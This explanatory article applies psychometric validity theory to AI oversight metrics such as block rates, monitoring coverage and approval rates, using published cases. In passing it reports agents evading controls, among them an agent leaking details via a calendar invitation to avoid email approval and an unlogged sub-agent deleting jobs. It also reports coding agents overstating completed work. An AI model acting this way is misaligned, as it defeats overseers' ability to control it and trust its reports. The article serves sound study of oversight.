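# When AI Governance Metrics Measure the Wrong Construct

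## What oversight tools record and what the numbers are used for

AI governance metrics are numbers that companies and regulators use to judge how much risk an AI system poses and how well people oversee it. Most come from software logs. They include how many actions a control blocked, how many a person approved, what share of the activity a monitor examined, and how much code AI wrote. Such a metric can be named for one property but measure another. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of testing people, have studied this problem for about seventy years, mostly in exams and questionnaires, and much of what they have learned also applies to logs.

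Suppose a company lets AI agents do part of its office work. A dashboard shows that the company's controls blocked 1,000 agent actions one month and 900 the next. A manager concludes from the drop that the agents have become safer.

The number of blocked requests may fall from one month to the next because agents are following the rules better. It may also fall because the agents did less work, for example during a holiday or after a large customer left, or because fewer of their tasks involved restricted files or sending anything outside the company. A new version of the model may also give up after one refusal where the old version repeated the same forbidden request five times. The count then drops even though just as many tasks lead to a forbidden request.

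The count of blocked actions may also have fallen because the controls changed. An engineer may have loosened a rule that annoyed people. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* shows that Amazon's policy tool for agents can either enforce rules or only log the verdicts, so changing one setting could reduce the number of recorded blocks while the agents behave exactly as before. Or the agents may have found a way around the controls, which lowers the count but raises the risk. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that needs approval to email an outsider and instead adds the outsider to a meeting, so that the calendar invitation carries the details out of the company.

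Two monthly totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The number of actions the agents took each month would help test the first. Testing the others requires evidence about the work, the rules, and the routes that no control monitors.

### Between the agent and the world

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. An agent works in a loop. In the version described in *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory and proposes an action. A checking component validates the proposal before the action runs, and the result feeds into the next round.

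Oversight tooling is the software and procedures that record, check or block an AI system's actions, or send them to a person for review. Much of it operates after a system proposes an action and before the action runs. For example, the gateway described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and allows or denies it based on the customer's policies. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked the user before every file write and shell command by default on most plans. In its auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews each tool call before it runs. In Tallam's design, the tooling can also pause an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it,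 or roll it back. Other tools only read transcripts after the work is finished.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have converged on the same process, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a human, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. These records make it possible to count approvals later.

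Telemetry is the name for records that a system produces automatically as it runs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists the minimum that such records should hold for agents:

- identifiers for the session and the user, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policies
- the agent's plan and its choice of tools
- every tool call, with its arguments, permission checks, outputs and errors
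- policy decisions, redactions and violations
- alerts, approvals and human takeovers

Nearly everything on the list happens inside the system. The record includes an action's later effects on a customer's account, or on a patient, only if some tool reports them back.

### The common metrics and their denominators

A metric is a number calculated from recorded events using a fixed rule. Eight metrics are common in the oversight of agents. Their definitions vary between products, and the ones below are the simplest.

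| Metric | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Actions that a monitor examined | All actions the agents took |
| Flag rate | Actions that the monitor marked as suspicious | Actions that the monitor examined |
| Block rate | Proposed actions that a control stopped | Proposed actions that reached the control |
| Policy violation rate | Tasks with at least one recorded breach of a rule | All tasks |
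| Human intervention rate | Tasks in which a person stepped in | All tasks |
| Approval rate | Requests that reviewers approved | Requests that reviewers decided |
| Override rate | Automated decisions that a person reversed | Automated decisions that a person reviewed |
| Incident count | Events that staff recorded as incidents in a period | None |

The manager's figure of 900 is the numerator of a block rate with the denominator missing.

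Xu defines the violation rate over N tasks as (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N, where qᵢ is 1 if task i involved a violation and 0 otherwise. The intervention rate has the same form, with qᵢ replaced by hᵢ, which is 1 if a supervisor had to approve, correct or roll back something in task i and 0 otherwise. Xu also defines interventions per step as the total number of interventions divided by the total number of steps the agents took.

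A violation rate can vary greatly depending on whether it is calculated per task or per step. If agents carry out 100 tasks of 100 steps each, and ten of the tasks contain one violation each, the rate is 10% per task but 0.1% per step (10 in 10,000). *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) uses the share of runs that break at least one rule. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the share of actions within a session that are violations, and suggests that in safety-critical systems a share above 0.02 should trigger escalation and a new validation. If each task is a session, the ten with a violation each have a share of 0.01, too low to trigger escalation, although the framework blocks any breach of a hard constraint regardless of the rate.

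Papers also use the same terms for different measures. Xu defines an intervention as a human supervisor stepping in. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines it as any decision that prevents immediate unrestricted execution, including when software moves an action into a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no person involved. Definitions of "coverage" differ too. *A Policy Algebra* computes it as the share of listed risk findings that some control addresses, and adds that coverage does not prove security. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* uses "coverage rate" for the share of actions with complete traces. Tallam measures the share of seven points in the agent's loop at which the tooling can step in, so a system that can intervene only at the moment of action scores one seventh. The same product could reach 100% on one of these coverage measures and do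 badly on another.

A low violation rate is also easy to achieve. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a policy engine can get a perfect violation score by blocking every task, though it then delivers no useful work.

Some published metrics come closer to what a manager would want. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines escalation recall as the share of episodes requiring escalation in which the system escalated before acting. Tallam defines a false-deny rate for actions that the tooling stopped but a correct policy would have allowed. Computing either metric requires someone to decide case by case what should have happened, which ordinary telemetry does not record.

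### Construct, proxy, reliability, validity

The manager cared about how likely the agents were to cause serious harm, not about the blocks themselves. Psychometricians call this kind of property a construct, meaning something people want to measure but cannot observe directly. The effectiveness of human oversight is another construct.

To estimate how much autonomy Claude Code exercises in practice, Anthropic measured how long it works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic calls the length of these stretches an imperfect proxy for autonomy, which is harder to measure directly. A more capable model shortens the stretches by finishing the same job sooner, while users lengthen them by attempting more ambitious jobs. The user base was also growing and changing throughout the period,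 and the measured time combines all of these effects.

Reliability is how far repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. Validity is how far evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of a metric. A count of human approvals can be reliable without being valid. It is highly reliable because the log records each click on "approve", so anyone who recounts the clicks reaches the same total. But it is not a valid measure of safety review if people often approve dangerous actions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a study from Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers each met a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused it, so a log would record more than eight in ten of those commands as human-approved, and a company that took each approval to mean "a person checked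 this action and found it safe" would be wrong about them.

More often, the evidence for an interpretation is missing. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) scores how well agents that act in simulated homes stay within policy and recover from faults. Other teams can repeat the runs because the random seed is fixed and the scenarios are published. But no one has yet shown that a high score predicts better results in real deployment, as the paper acknowledges. Testing this would take long studies of incident rates and audit findings.

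Engineers also call an agent reliable when it behaves consistently, which differs from the reliability of a metric. Agent reliability does not guarantee safety either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals that its user never intended.

### What people decide with these numbers

The most formal use of these numbers is in deciding whether to release an agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends hard limits that an agent must meet before launch. For safety-critical uses, its rule of thumb is a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% on a bank of high-risk scenarios, close to zero breaches of hard rules, and a minimum share of actions with complete records. The limits also apply after launch. During a limited live release, a violation should trigger an automatic return to the previous version.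 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives a milder example, in which a customer-service agent must reach minimum scores for consistency and predictability before it leaves its pilot. The same paper warns that such scores could justify premature deployment if people treat them as sufficient.

Once an agent is in use, its operators must decide how much it may do without human review. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued to NIST, the US standards agency, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. It supported the change with the study of the dangerous command, in which people refused the command 13.6% of the time and auto mode would have blocked it 89% of the time. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click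 "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's further results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The dangerous-command study has an advantage over a count of blocks because the experimenters planted the command themselves and could see every miss.

Boards and regulators also receive these numbers. *Traccia* (2026), which presents a governance platform, argues that static compliance work does not suit systems that adapt as they run, and proposes turning telemetry into machine-verifiable evidence of compliance while the agent is still working. This would give a regulator fresher evidence than an annual document, but would not by itself show that the logged quantity bears on the risk that concerns the regulator. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that weak validity, a problem of scientific quality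 in an academic comparison, is a governance failure when the measurement supports a deployment decision, a safety certificate or a regulatory claim.

### Why people choose logged quantities

Oversight tools record these quantities mostly because they are already available. AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, produces a set of metrics by default, and AWS offers dashboards for session count, response time, duration, token usage (the volume of text the model processes) and error rates. Nobody has to design a study or pay a reviewer to collect them. The figures arrive in real time, whereas an expert audit or an exercise with hired attackers takes weeks and describes the system as it was on those dates.

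What a dashboard shows depends partly on what is convenient to measure. Microsoft says administrators can use the overview page of Agent 365, its console for managing agents, to "quickly assess the scale, health, and risk posture" of their agents. *Control 2.25*, a guide to the console, lists the page's headline tiles as the number of registered agents, active users, total sessions, the exception rate and agent runtime over the last 30 days. Four of the five measure how much people use agents. The other measures exceptions, and Microsoft gives errors in conversation as an example. An administrator could learn a lot about scale from these tiles, something about health, and very little about risk.

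A better reason for turning to logs is that serious harm is rare and comes too late to guide decisions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* classes permission denials among the leading indicators, which change early, and incident reports among the lagging ones. Measuring rare harm directly is slow. To conclude with 95% confidence that the catastrophic event rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 independent test runs that resemble real use and produce no catastrophe. By contrast, a control that blocks thirty actions a day gives a manager data to plot within the first week.

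## What it means for a metric to be valid

A week of data on blocked actions is evidence about risk only if blocks and harm are related as the manager assumes. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the early 1950s. An employer can check an aptitude test against how well applicants later do the job, but a psychologist testing how prone people are to anxiety has no equally definite standard, because a psychiatrist's ratings of the same people may be no more accurate than the test.

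### A network of expected relations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to examine such a test without a perfect measure to compare it with. The investigator derives observable predictions from a theory of the construct and checks them. In their example, scores on an imaginary test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) The test could equally measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but almost none with social class or career aims. Of the two interpretations, only anxiety fits all of these results.

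The predictions come from what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and with observable quantities. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve things people can observe.

The manager's belief that fewer blocks mean safer agents also implies a small network of predictions. If the belief is right, a model that developers have trained to ignore rules should trigger more blocks than an ordinary model on the same tasks. The number of blocks should fall after training that makes the model more obedient. It should not change much when a holiday halves the agents' workload. The manager's raw monthly count fails this last test because it falls when the agents do less work.

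A prediction can fail even when the metric is sound. If the obedience training leaves the number of blocks unchanged, the count may be a poor measure of how readily the agents break rules. But the training may not have worked, or the test tasks may have given the agents too few reasons to break a rule. Cronbach and Meehl listed the same possibilities for psychological tests: a bad test, a wrong theory or a faulty experiment. They held that an investigator who responds by changing the test or the theory must collect fresh data.

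They also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same 900 blocks could be a good basis for deciding how many staff should handle agents' requests for exceptions and still be a bad basis for deciding that the agents are safe, so each inference needs its own evidence.

People who use a metric must also mean the same thing by the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others, while a colleague includes repressed hostility. The same result may convince the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness and the first psychologist that it does not. Similarly, a lawyer may use "oversight" to mean that the company can name a responsible person for every action, and a log of approvals is good evidence of that. A safety engineer who uses the word to mean that reviewers stop dangerous actions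 learns little from the same log.

A metric may become more trustworthy than the human judgments originally used to check it. Early thermometers earned trust partly because they agreed with the sense of touch, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, a monitor that reads agents' transcripts could be checked against human labels at first and later expose errors in them. But thermometers also gave more regular results than touch did, such as consistent melting points, and physicists developed a theory of why they worked. Agreement with human labels alone would not make a monitor more trustworthy than those labels.

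This approach is weak for AI because the network contains few established laws. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology had only crude, half-explicit laws, which left its constructs vague, and even fewer established laws connect an AI agent's logs with serious harm. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the 1955 advice to quantify construct validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test. Until there is evidence that the test is valid, a practitioner may use its scores for suggestions to confirm by other means, but not for final decisions.

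### One judgment and five kinds of evidence

By the 1980s, testers commonly divided validity into three types, based on a test's content, its correlation with an outside criterion, and the construct it was meant to measure. They often treated the types as substitutes, so a test publisher could choose whichever was easiest to show. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, objected to this in 1989. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he describes validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score.

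This standard is demanding because it covers actions as well as interpretations. If a company finds that tasks with low scores from its monitor are nearly always harmless, that supports interpreting a low score as a sign that a task is harmless. To justify ending human review of those tasks, the company also needs to know what the reviewers would have caught and what they will do with the time saved. Messick meant the principles to apply well beyond exams, to measures of groups, objects and institutions, such as a school's dropout rate, so they also apply to metrics from software logs. Messick also named two general threats to validity. A measure may leave out part of the construct, or it may be affected by things outside it.

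*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is joint guidance from three US associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). According to Sireci and Padilla, the 2014 edition builds a case for validity from five kinds of evidence. The table applies them to one metric, the share of important agent actions that a person approved before they ran. We assume that a company takes a high share as a sign of effective oversight. The findings in the last column are invented.

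| Kind of evidence | What the company would need to find out | A finding that would count against the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the actions that people must approve include the ones that could do serious harm | Agents can send customer data out in calendar invitations, which need no approval |
| Response processes | Whether reviewers read and understand a request before they click | Most approvals take under two seconds, and few reviewers open the attached file |
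| Internal structure | Whether the approvals in the total belong together | Reviewers check payments carefully but wave through changes to code |
| Relations to other variables | Whether a separate audit finds fewer harmful actions in teams with a higher share | The audit finds no difference between teams |
| Consequences of testing | What changes once managers use the figure | Managers set a target of 100%, and reviewers speed up to meet it |

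Evidence about response processes is especially useful here because the log records only the click. Messick suggested asking test-takers to think aloud, recording their eye movements, and timing the parts of a task. A company could do all of this with a few reviewers in an afternoon. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command supplied related evidence.

A company cannot just count how many of the five kinds of evidence it has, because strong evidence of one kind does not make up for a serious failure in another. The importance of each kind also depends on the claim. Michael Kane treats validation as a chain of inferences from a score to a decision, which gives a way to find where evidence is most needed.

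### Whether the attribute causes the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes mercury expand.

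Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh's *Validity and Truth* defines a test as valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that the scores measure that attribute. Validity is then a fact about the test and does not depend on how much evidence anyone has, so a careful committee could judge a test valid and be wrong. Messick defines validity by how well the evidence supports a conclusion, so the same committee could be right about validity at the time and change its judgment when new evidence came in.

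The two definitions also lead to different research. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score, not how it relates to other attributes. For a count of blocked actions, an engineer would trace how an agent's readiness to break a rule leads to a request, how the gateway applies its policy to that request, and how the result is logged. At each step, the engineer would look for anything else that could change the count, such as a looser policy or an agent that repeats its requests. Engineers can do this more easily than psychologists because they can change one part of the system and run the same task again.

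But the definition only works if there is an attribute to measure. People disagree about whether "risk" names one.

### What kind of thing risk is

Psychometricians call an observed quantity that stands as a sign of a construct an indicator. There are two main ways to connect them. With reflective indicators, the construct causes the indicators. In the simplest model, each indicator x is

x = λη + ε

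where η is the construct, λ is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and ε is everything else that affects the indicator. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models in this way. If several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that is better at it should tend to do better on all of them.

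With formative indicators, the indicators make up the construct or cause it:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

Here each γ is the weight of an indicator, and ζ is whatever part of the construct the indicators miss. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which *Formative and Reflective Models* builds from education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood. Someone who finishes college gains status even if their job, income and neighbourhood stay the same. A promotion also raises status without changing the person's education.

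Risk could be a reflective construct if it means an agent's readiness to do harmful things. A agent more ready to do harm would make more forbidden requests, try more ways around controls and trigger more alerts, so these indicators should rise and fall together when the tasks and controls stay the same. Dropping one of several good indicators would make the measurement less precise but would not change what it measures. To validate the metric, researchers could train models to be more or less ready to break rules and check whether the indicators rise and fall accordingly.

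This interpretation fails if agents respond to the controls, for example by looking for an unmonitored route when they expect a block. Indicators can also move in opposite directions for ordinary reasons. If a company blocks more requests automatically, fewer will reach human reviewers, so reviewers may refuse fewer.

When a board asks how risky a deployment is, it usually wants a forecast of how likely serious harm is over the next year and how bad it could be. The answer depends on the agent's behaviour, but also on its permissions, the controls, the reviewers and any attackers. Last month's log entries can help predict a future harm, even though that harm cannot have caused them. The natural way to validate a forecast is to compare it with what happens later.

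A metric can predict something well without measuring it. The number of agents a company runs may predict next month's incidents quite well, because more agents have more chances to go wrong. But it does not measure how dangerous each agent is, so under Borsboom and colleagues' definition it would not be a valid test of dangerousness, however well it predicted incidents. A board that only wants to know how many incidents to expect could still use the count. But harm is so rare that the company may replace the agents before it has enough outcomes to check the forecast.

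Many risk scores are summaries, not measurements of a tendency or forecasts. A company might add points for access to payments or customer data, for each unpatched vulnerability and for each step that runs without human review. These are formative indicators, which together define what the score means, so leaving one out changes that meaning. Giving an agent access to payments raises the score even if the agent never misbehaves. A low correlation between the indicators is not a fault, because there is no reason to expect agents with payment access to have more unpatched vulnerabilities.

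Bollen (2011), in *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models*, distinguishes two kinds of indicator that people often group together as "formative". Causal indicators affect a construct that is more than their sum, while composite indicators add up to a total. Bollen argues that validity matters most for causal indicators. An agent's access to payments, for instance, affects how much money it could lose, and the company could be wrong about the size of that effect. If "risk score" means only the total number of points, the company can be wrong only about the arithmetic, unless it treats the total as the chance of harm. Some methodologists have criticised the use of formative indicators in measurement. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) reply that these critics often fail to separate causal indicators from composites, or blame causal indicators for problems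 that all indicators share.

You cannot tell from correlations alone whether a formative or a reflective model is right, because formative indicators may happen to correlate strongly and poor reflective indicators may correlate weakly. Choosing between the models requires an argument, based on knowledge of the system, about whether the indicators cause the construct or the construct causes them.

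The causal account works better for oversight than for risk. The effectiveness of a review process can be understood as the chance that it stops a dangerous action if an agent proposes one. This is a property of the reviewers and the software, and it exists even in a month with no dangerous actions, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Effective oversight causes refusals only when an agent proposes something dangerous, so a month without refusals could result from either excellent agents or inattentive reviewers. The number of reviewers and their hours of training are causes of effective oversight, and a company that reports them as proof of effectiveness is assuming that they worked.

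### An accurate score with bad consequences

Suppose a monitor labels 9,000 of a company's 10,000 monthly tasks "low risk", and nine of those 9,000 turn out to be harmful. The label is accurate if it means that about one task in a thousand is harmful. Reviewers used to catch six of every nine such harmful tasks. Now they skip every task with the label, so all nine reach customers instead of three. Does that make the label invalid?

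One reason to consider consequences when judging a label's validity is that people create the label in order to act on it. Messick argued that value judgments and consequences are part of what a score means, so a validation that ignores them is incomplete. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, emphasises that once an organisation acts on a measure, people change their behaviour, and the measure then describes a different situation from the one in which the organisation checked it. Calling the label valid could also mislead a regulator into thinking the whole arrangement has been approved.

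Borsboom and colleagues' definition, by contrast, leaves consequences out of validity. A thermometer is no less accurate because a hospital sends a patient home too early. Likewise, the monitor still sorts the tasks correctly, and replacing it would not bring the reviewers back. Separating the monitor's validity from the consequences of its use helps the company see that it should change the review policy.

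Messick's position was narrower than many summaries suggest. He held that bad consequences count against the validity of a test's use only when they come from a fault in the measurement, such as a missing part of the construct. Otherwise, he considered them a problem of social policy. By this standard, the monitor's label could still be valid as a description of tasks, because the extra harm came from the decision to stop reading.

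Writing the claim out in full resolves part of the disagreement. After the reviewers stop, "About one in a thousand of these tasks is harmful" is still true, but "About three harmful tasks a month get past us" no longer is, so anyone who takes the label as a measure of the company's remaining risk is making a measurement error. People can still disagree about whether "valid" should describe only the claim or also the decision. The 2014 Standards tie validity to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, so the label can be valid for deciding what to read first but not for deciding what nobody needs to read. Shepard (2016) also wants researchers to evaluate validity for particular uses, but considers Messick's table a mistake because it separated interpretation from use and evidence from consequences, which led people to treat closely connected matters as alternatives.

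### From psychological tests to AI systems

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computer scientists studying unfair algorithms. They argued that many of the harms these algorithms cause come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use, is meant to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police arrest some innocent people and never arrest many offenders, so arrest records depend on policing as well as on crime.

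Their other main example comes from American hospitals, which used software to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated high costs as high need. Patients with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill. Obermeyer and colleagues had analysed one such system. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

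An incident count in AI governance resembles arrests and medical costs. It depends on how much harm the agents do, but also on how hard the staff look for it. A team with good investigators may report more incidents than a careless team whose agents do more damage. If managers reward low counts, they may give the careless team more freedom. Jacobs argues that such choices of measure are governance decisions, though organisations often make them without saying so. For example, an engineer who decides what the software records as an "incident" also sets part of the company's safety policy.

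In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) set out how to make these decisions openly. They start with a background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a word. They then choose an explicit definition, called the systematized concept, and specify which observable things it causes or consists of. After that, they build an instrument, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters, and use it to produce measurements. In their example, someone who wants to measure demeaning text first chooses the social groups to cover and the language patterns that count, such as comparing people to animals, and only later chooses the raters.

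For human oversight, the background concept might include legal responsibility, the power to stop an agent, and the ability to notice danger. A company could settle on the definition "the share of harmful payment requests that a reviewer refuses before the money leaves". It would still need an instrument, which includes a set of requests, a rule for deciding which are harmful, and a way to record what reviewers do. But without reading any code, lawyers, customers and regulators can already object that the definition leaves out data leaks. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the loose concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured. A dashboard that starts with whatever the log contains has a similar problem, because the instrument exists before anyone has chosen a definition.

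*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often researchers argue for the validity of their benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 of those for full review.

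Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as people intend, often relied on contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

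Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all of which had passed peer review at leading conferences, presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Even this figure is generous, because the review counted even a suggestion that a benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. The individual judgments are also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and it did not examine the operational metrics on company dashboards.

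## From a log entry to a decision: the validity argument

Companies that do look for evidence can still test the wrong inference. An engineer might spend a month confirming that a dashboard counts blocked actions correctly when the real doubt is whether blocks are related to harm. The psychometrician Michael Kane's chain of inferences guards against this. The person using a score writes down each inference between the raw record and the decision, then looks for evidence that supports it and for reasons it might fail. Kane first set out the method in 1992, expanded it in 2006 and revised it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013).

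### Four inferences from a test to a decision

Suppose a college uses a 30-question algebra test to decide which new students can start calculus. One student gets 12 questions right, and the college sends her to a remedial algebra course.

Scoring is the inference from the marks on her paper to a score of 12. It would fail if the answer key had mistakes. Generalisation is the inference from her score on these 30 questions to how she would do on the many similar questions the college could have set. It could fail if this version happened to include ten questions on logarithms, which her school never taught, and she would have got 20 right on another version. Extrapolation is the inference from her test performance to something outside the test, in this case her work in a calculus class. It could fail if she is slow but careful, because such a student may do badly in a 40-minute test and well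 on weekly homework. Decision, the last inference, goes from the prediction that she would struggle in calculus to the choice of a remedial course. It fails if the course does not help, even when the prediction is right.

Each inference rests on a warrant, a general rule that justifies the step. The warrant for extrapolation is that students with low scores usually do badly in calculus. The college can check this against the grades of past students. A defeater is a fact that would invalidate the inference. It is often a rival explanation of the same score, such as that the student works slowly. Kane took this way of analysing arguments from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

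Kane calls the written chain an interpretation/use argument and judges it by whether it is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible. A college that used the score only to suggest practice questions would need little evidence beyond a correct answer key. To use the score to keep students out of calculus, it needs evidence for all four inferences.

### What Anthropic counted in August 2026

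On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees the AI agents working inside the company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains these figures, an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude leads, and a breakdown of the company's computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents now pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents, and that the company worries about AI making more of the consequential decisions.

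Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, gives these figures for August:

- Coverage, the share of agent actions that pass through a monitor, was 100%.
- Controls blocked 0.002% of actions, or one in 50,000.
- People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used platform alone.

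Anthropic says this part of its post measures "how well the actions of AI agents are overseen". Coverage counts the actions that reached a monitor, whether or not the monitor judged them correctly. The block figure counts the actions that controls stopped, but nobody can tell whether they stopped most of the dangerous ones without knowing how many the agents attempted. The 50 weekly reviews show how much work reached people, but not how much should have.

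The research institute Data & Society (2026) studied how people oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory. It concluded that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. Coverage is evidence about observation, but even perfect coverage would not show whether Anthropic does the other three well.

### The monitoring claim in full

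A manager who sees a high coverage figure might reason: "We monitor nearly all agent actions, so we would stop a seriously harmful one. The agents can therefore work without human approval." The table splits this reasoning into Kane's four inferences, using an imaginary company with 95% coverage as an example.

| Inference | Step | Warrant | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From log entries to "a monitor examined 95% of agent actions in August" | The log lists every action, and "monitored" means that the monitor returned a verdict | Some agents run without logging, or the monitor crashes and the software still counts the action |
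| Generalisation | From August to other months, teams and models | August was typical | A new team starts using agents on a system that the monitor cannot read |
| Extrapolation | From "a monitor examines the actions" to "we would stop a seriously harmful one" | Harmful actions reach the monitor as often as others, the monitor recognises them, and someone acts in time | Harmful actions are concentrated in the unmonitored 5%, the monitor misses them, or the response comes too late |
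| Decision | From "we would stop a seriously harmful one" to "agents can work without approval" | The company can accept the harm that still gets through | A single missed action could do damage that nobody can undo |

Scoring has failed in practice, although it looks like the safest of the four because software does the counting. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee whose AI use was outside both Anthropic's logging and its automated transcript monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of its sub-agents deleted many jobs. People discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

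Agents missing from the log inflate a coverage figure because their actions are left out of the denominator. If agents take a million actions, the log holds 950,000 of them and a monitor examines all 950,000, the dashboard shows 100% coverage when the true figure is 95%. Outside testers who examined companies' monitoring in 2026 also found activity that the monitoring did not cover.

Anthropic disclosed a second failure of this kind in its risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on one stream of traffic for eleven months. According to the commentary on the risk report, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they flagged. A count of flags for that stream would have been zero no matter how many conversations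 should have been flagged. Anthropic later checked stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

Generalisation is difficult because agents behave differently in different places. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to look for sessions in which a coding agent badly oversold its work, for example by declaring a task complete after deleting the part it could not do. The rate was 1.8% in a public collection of sessions and 0.1% in sessions from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. An estimate based only on the Transluce sessions would have understated the public rate by a factor of 18.

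Coverage can vary just as much. According to the commentary, in the period covered by Anthropic's risk report, which ended in mid-July, the company's monitors read every transcript from one kind of internal traffic and about one in 5,000 from another. These monitors read transcripts after the agents had acted. The 100% for August may be consistent with this, because it may describe a different monitor or a system that Anthropic had since improved. But a reader needs to know which before applying the 100% to a particular team's agents.

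### How many harmful actions the company would stop

Most of the uncertainty in the manager's reasoning is in extrapolation, which contains three assumptions. The chance of stopping a seriously harmful action is

P(stopped, given harmful) = c × s × t

where c is the share of harmful actions that a monitor examines. The monitor's sensitivity, s, is the share of those that it flags. The last term, t, is the share of these true alerts that someone acts on in time. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

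Suppose agents attempt 1,000 seriously harmful actions. A monitor with 95% coverage examines 950 of them, and if its sensitivity is 80%, it flags 760. If the company acts in time on 70% of those alerts, it stops 532 of the actions, or about 53%.

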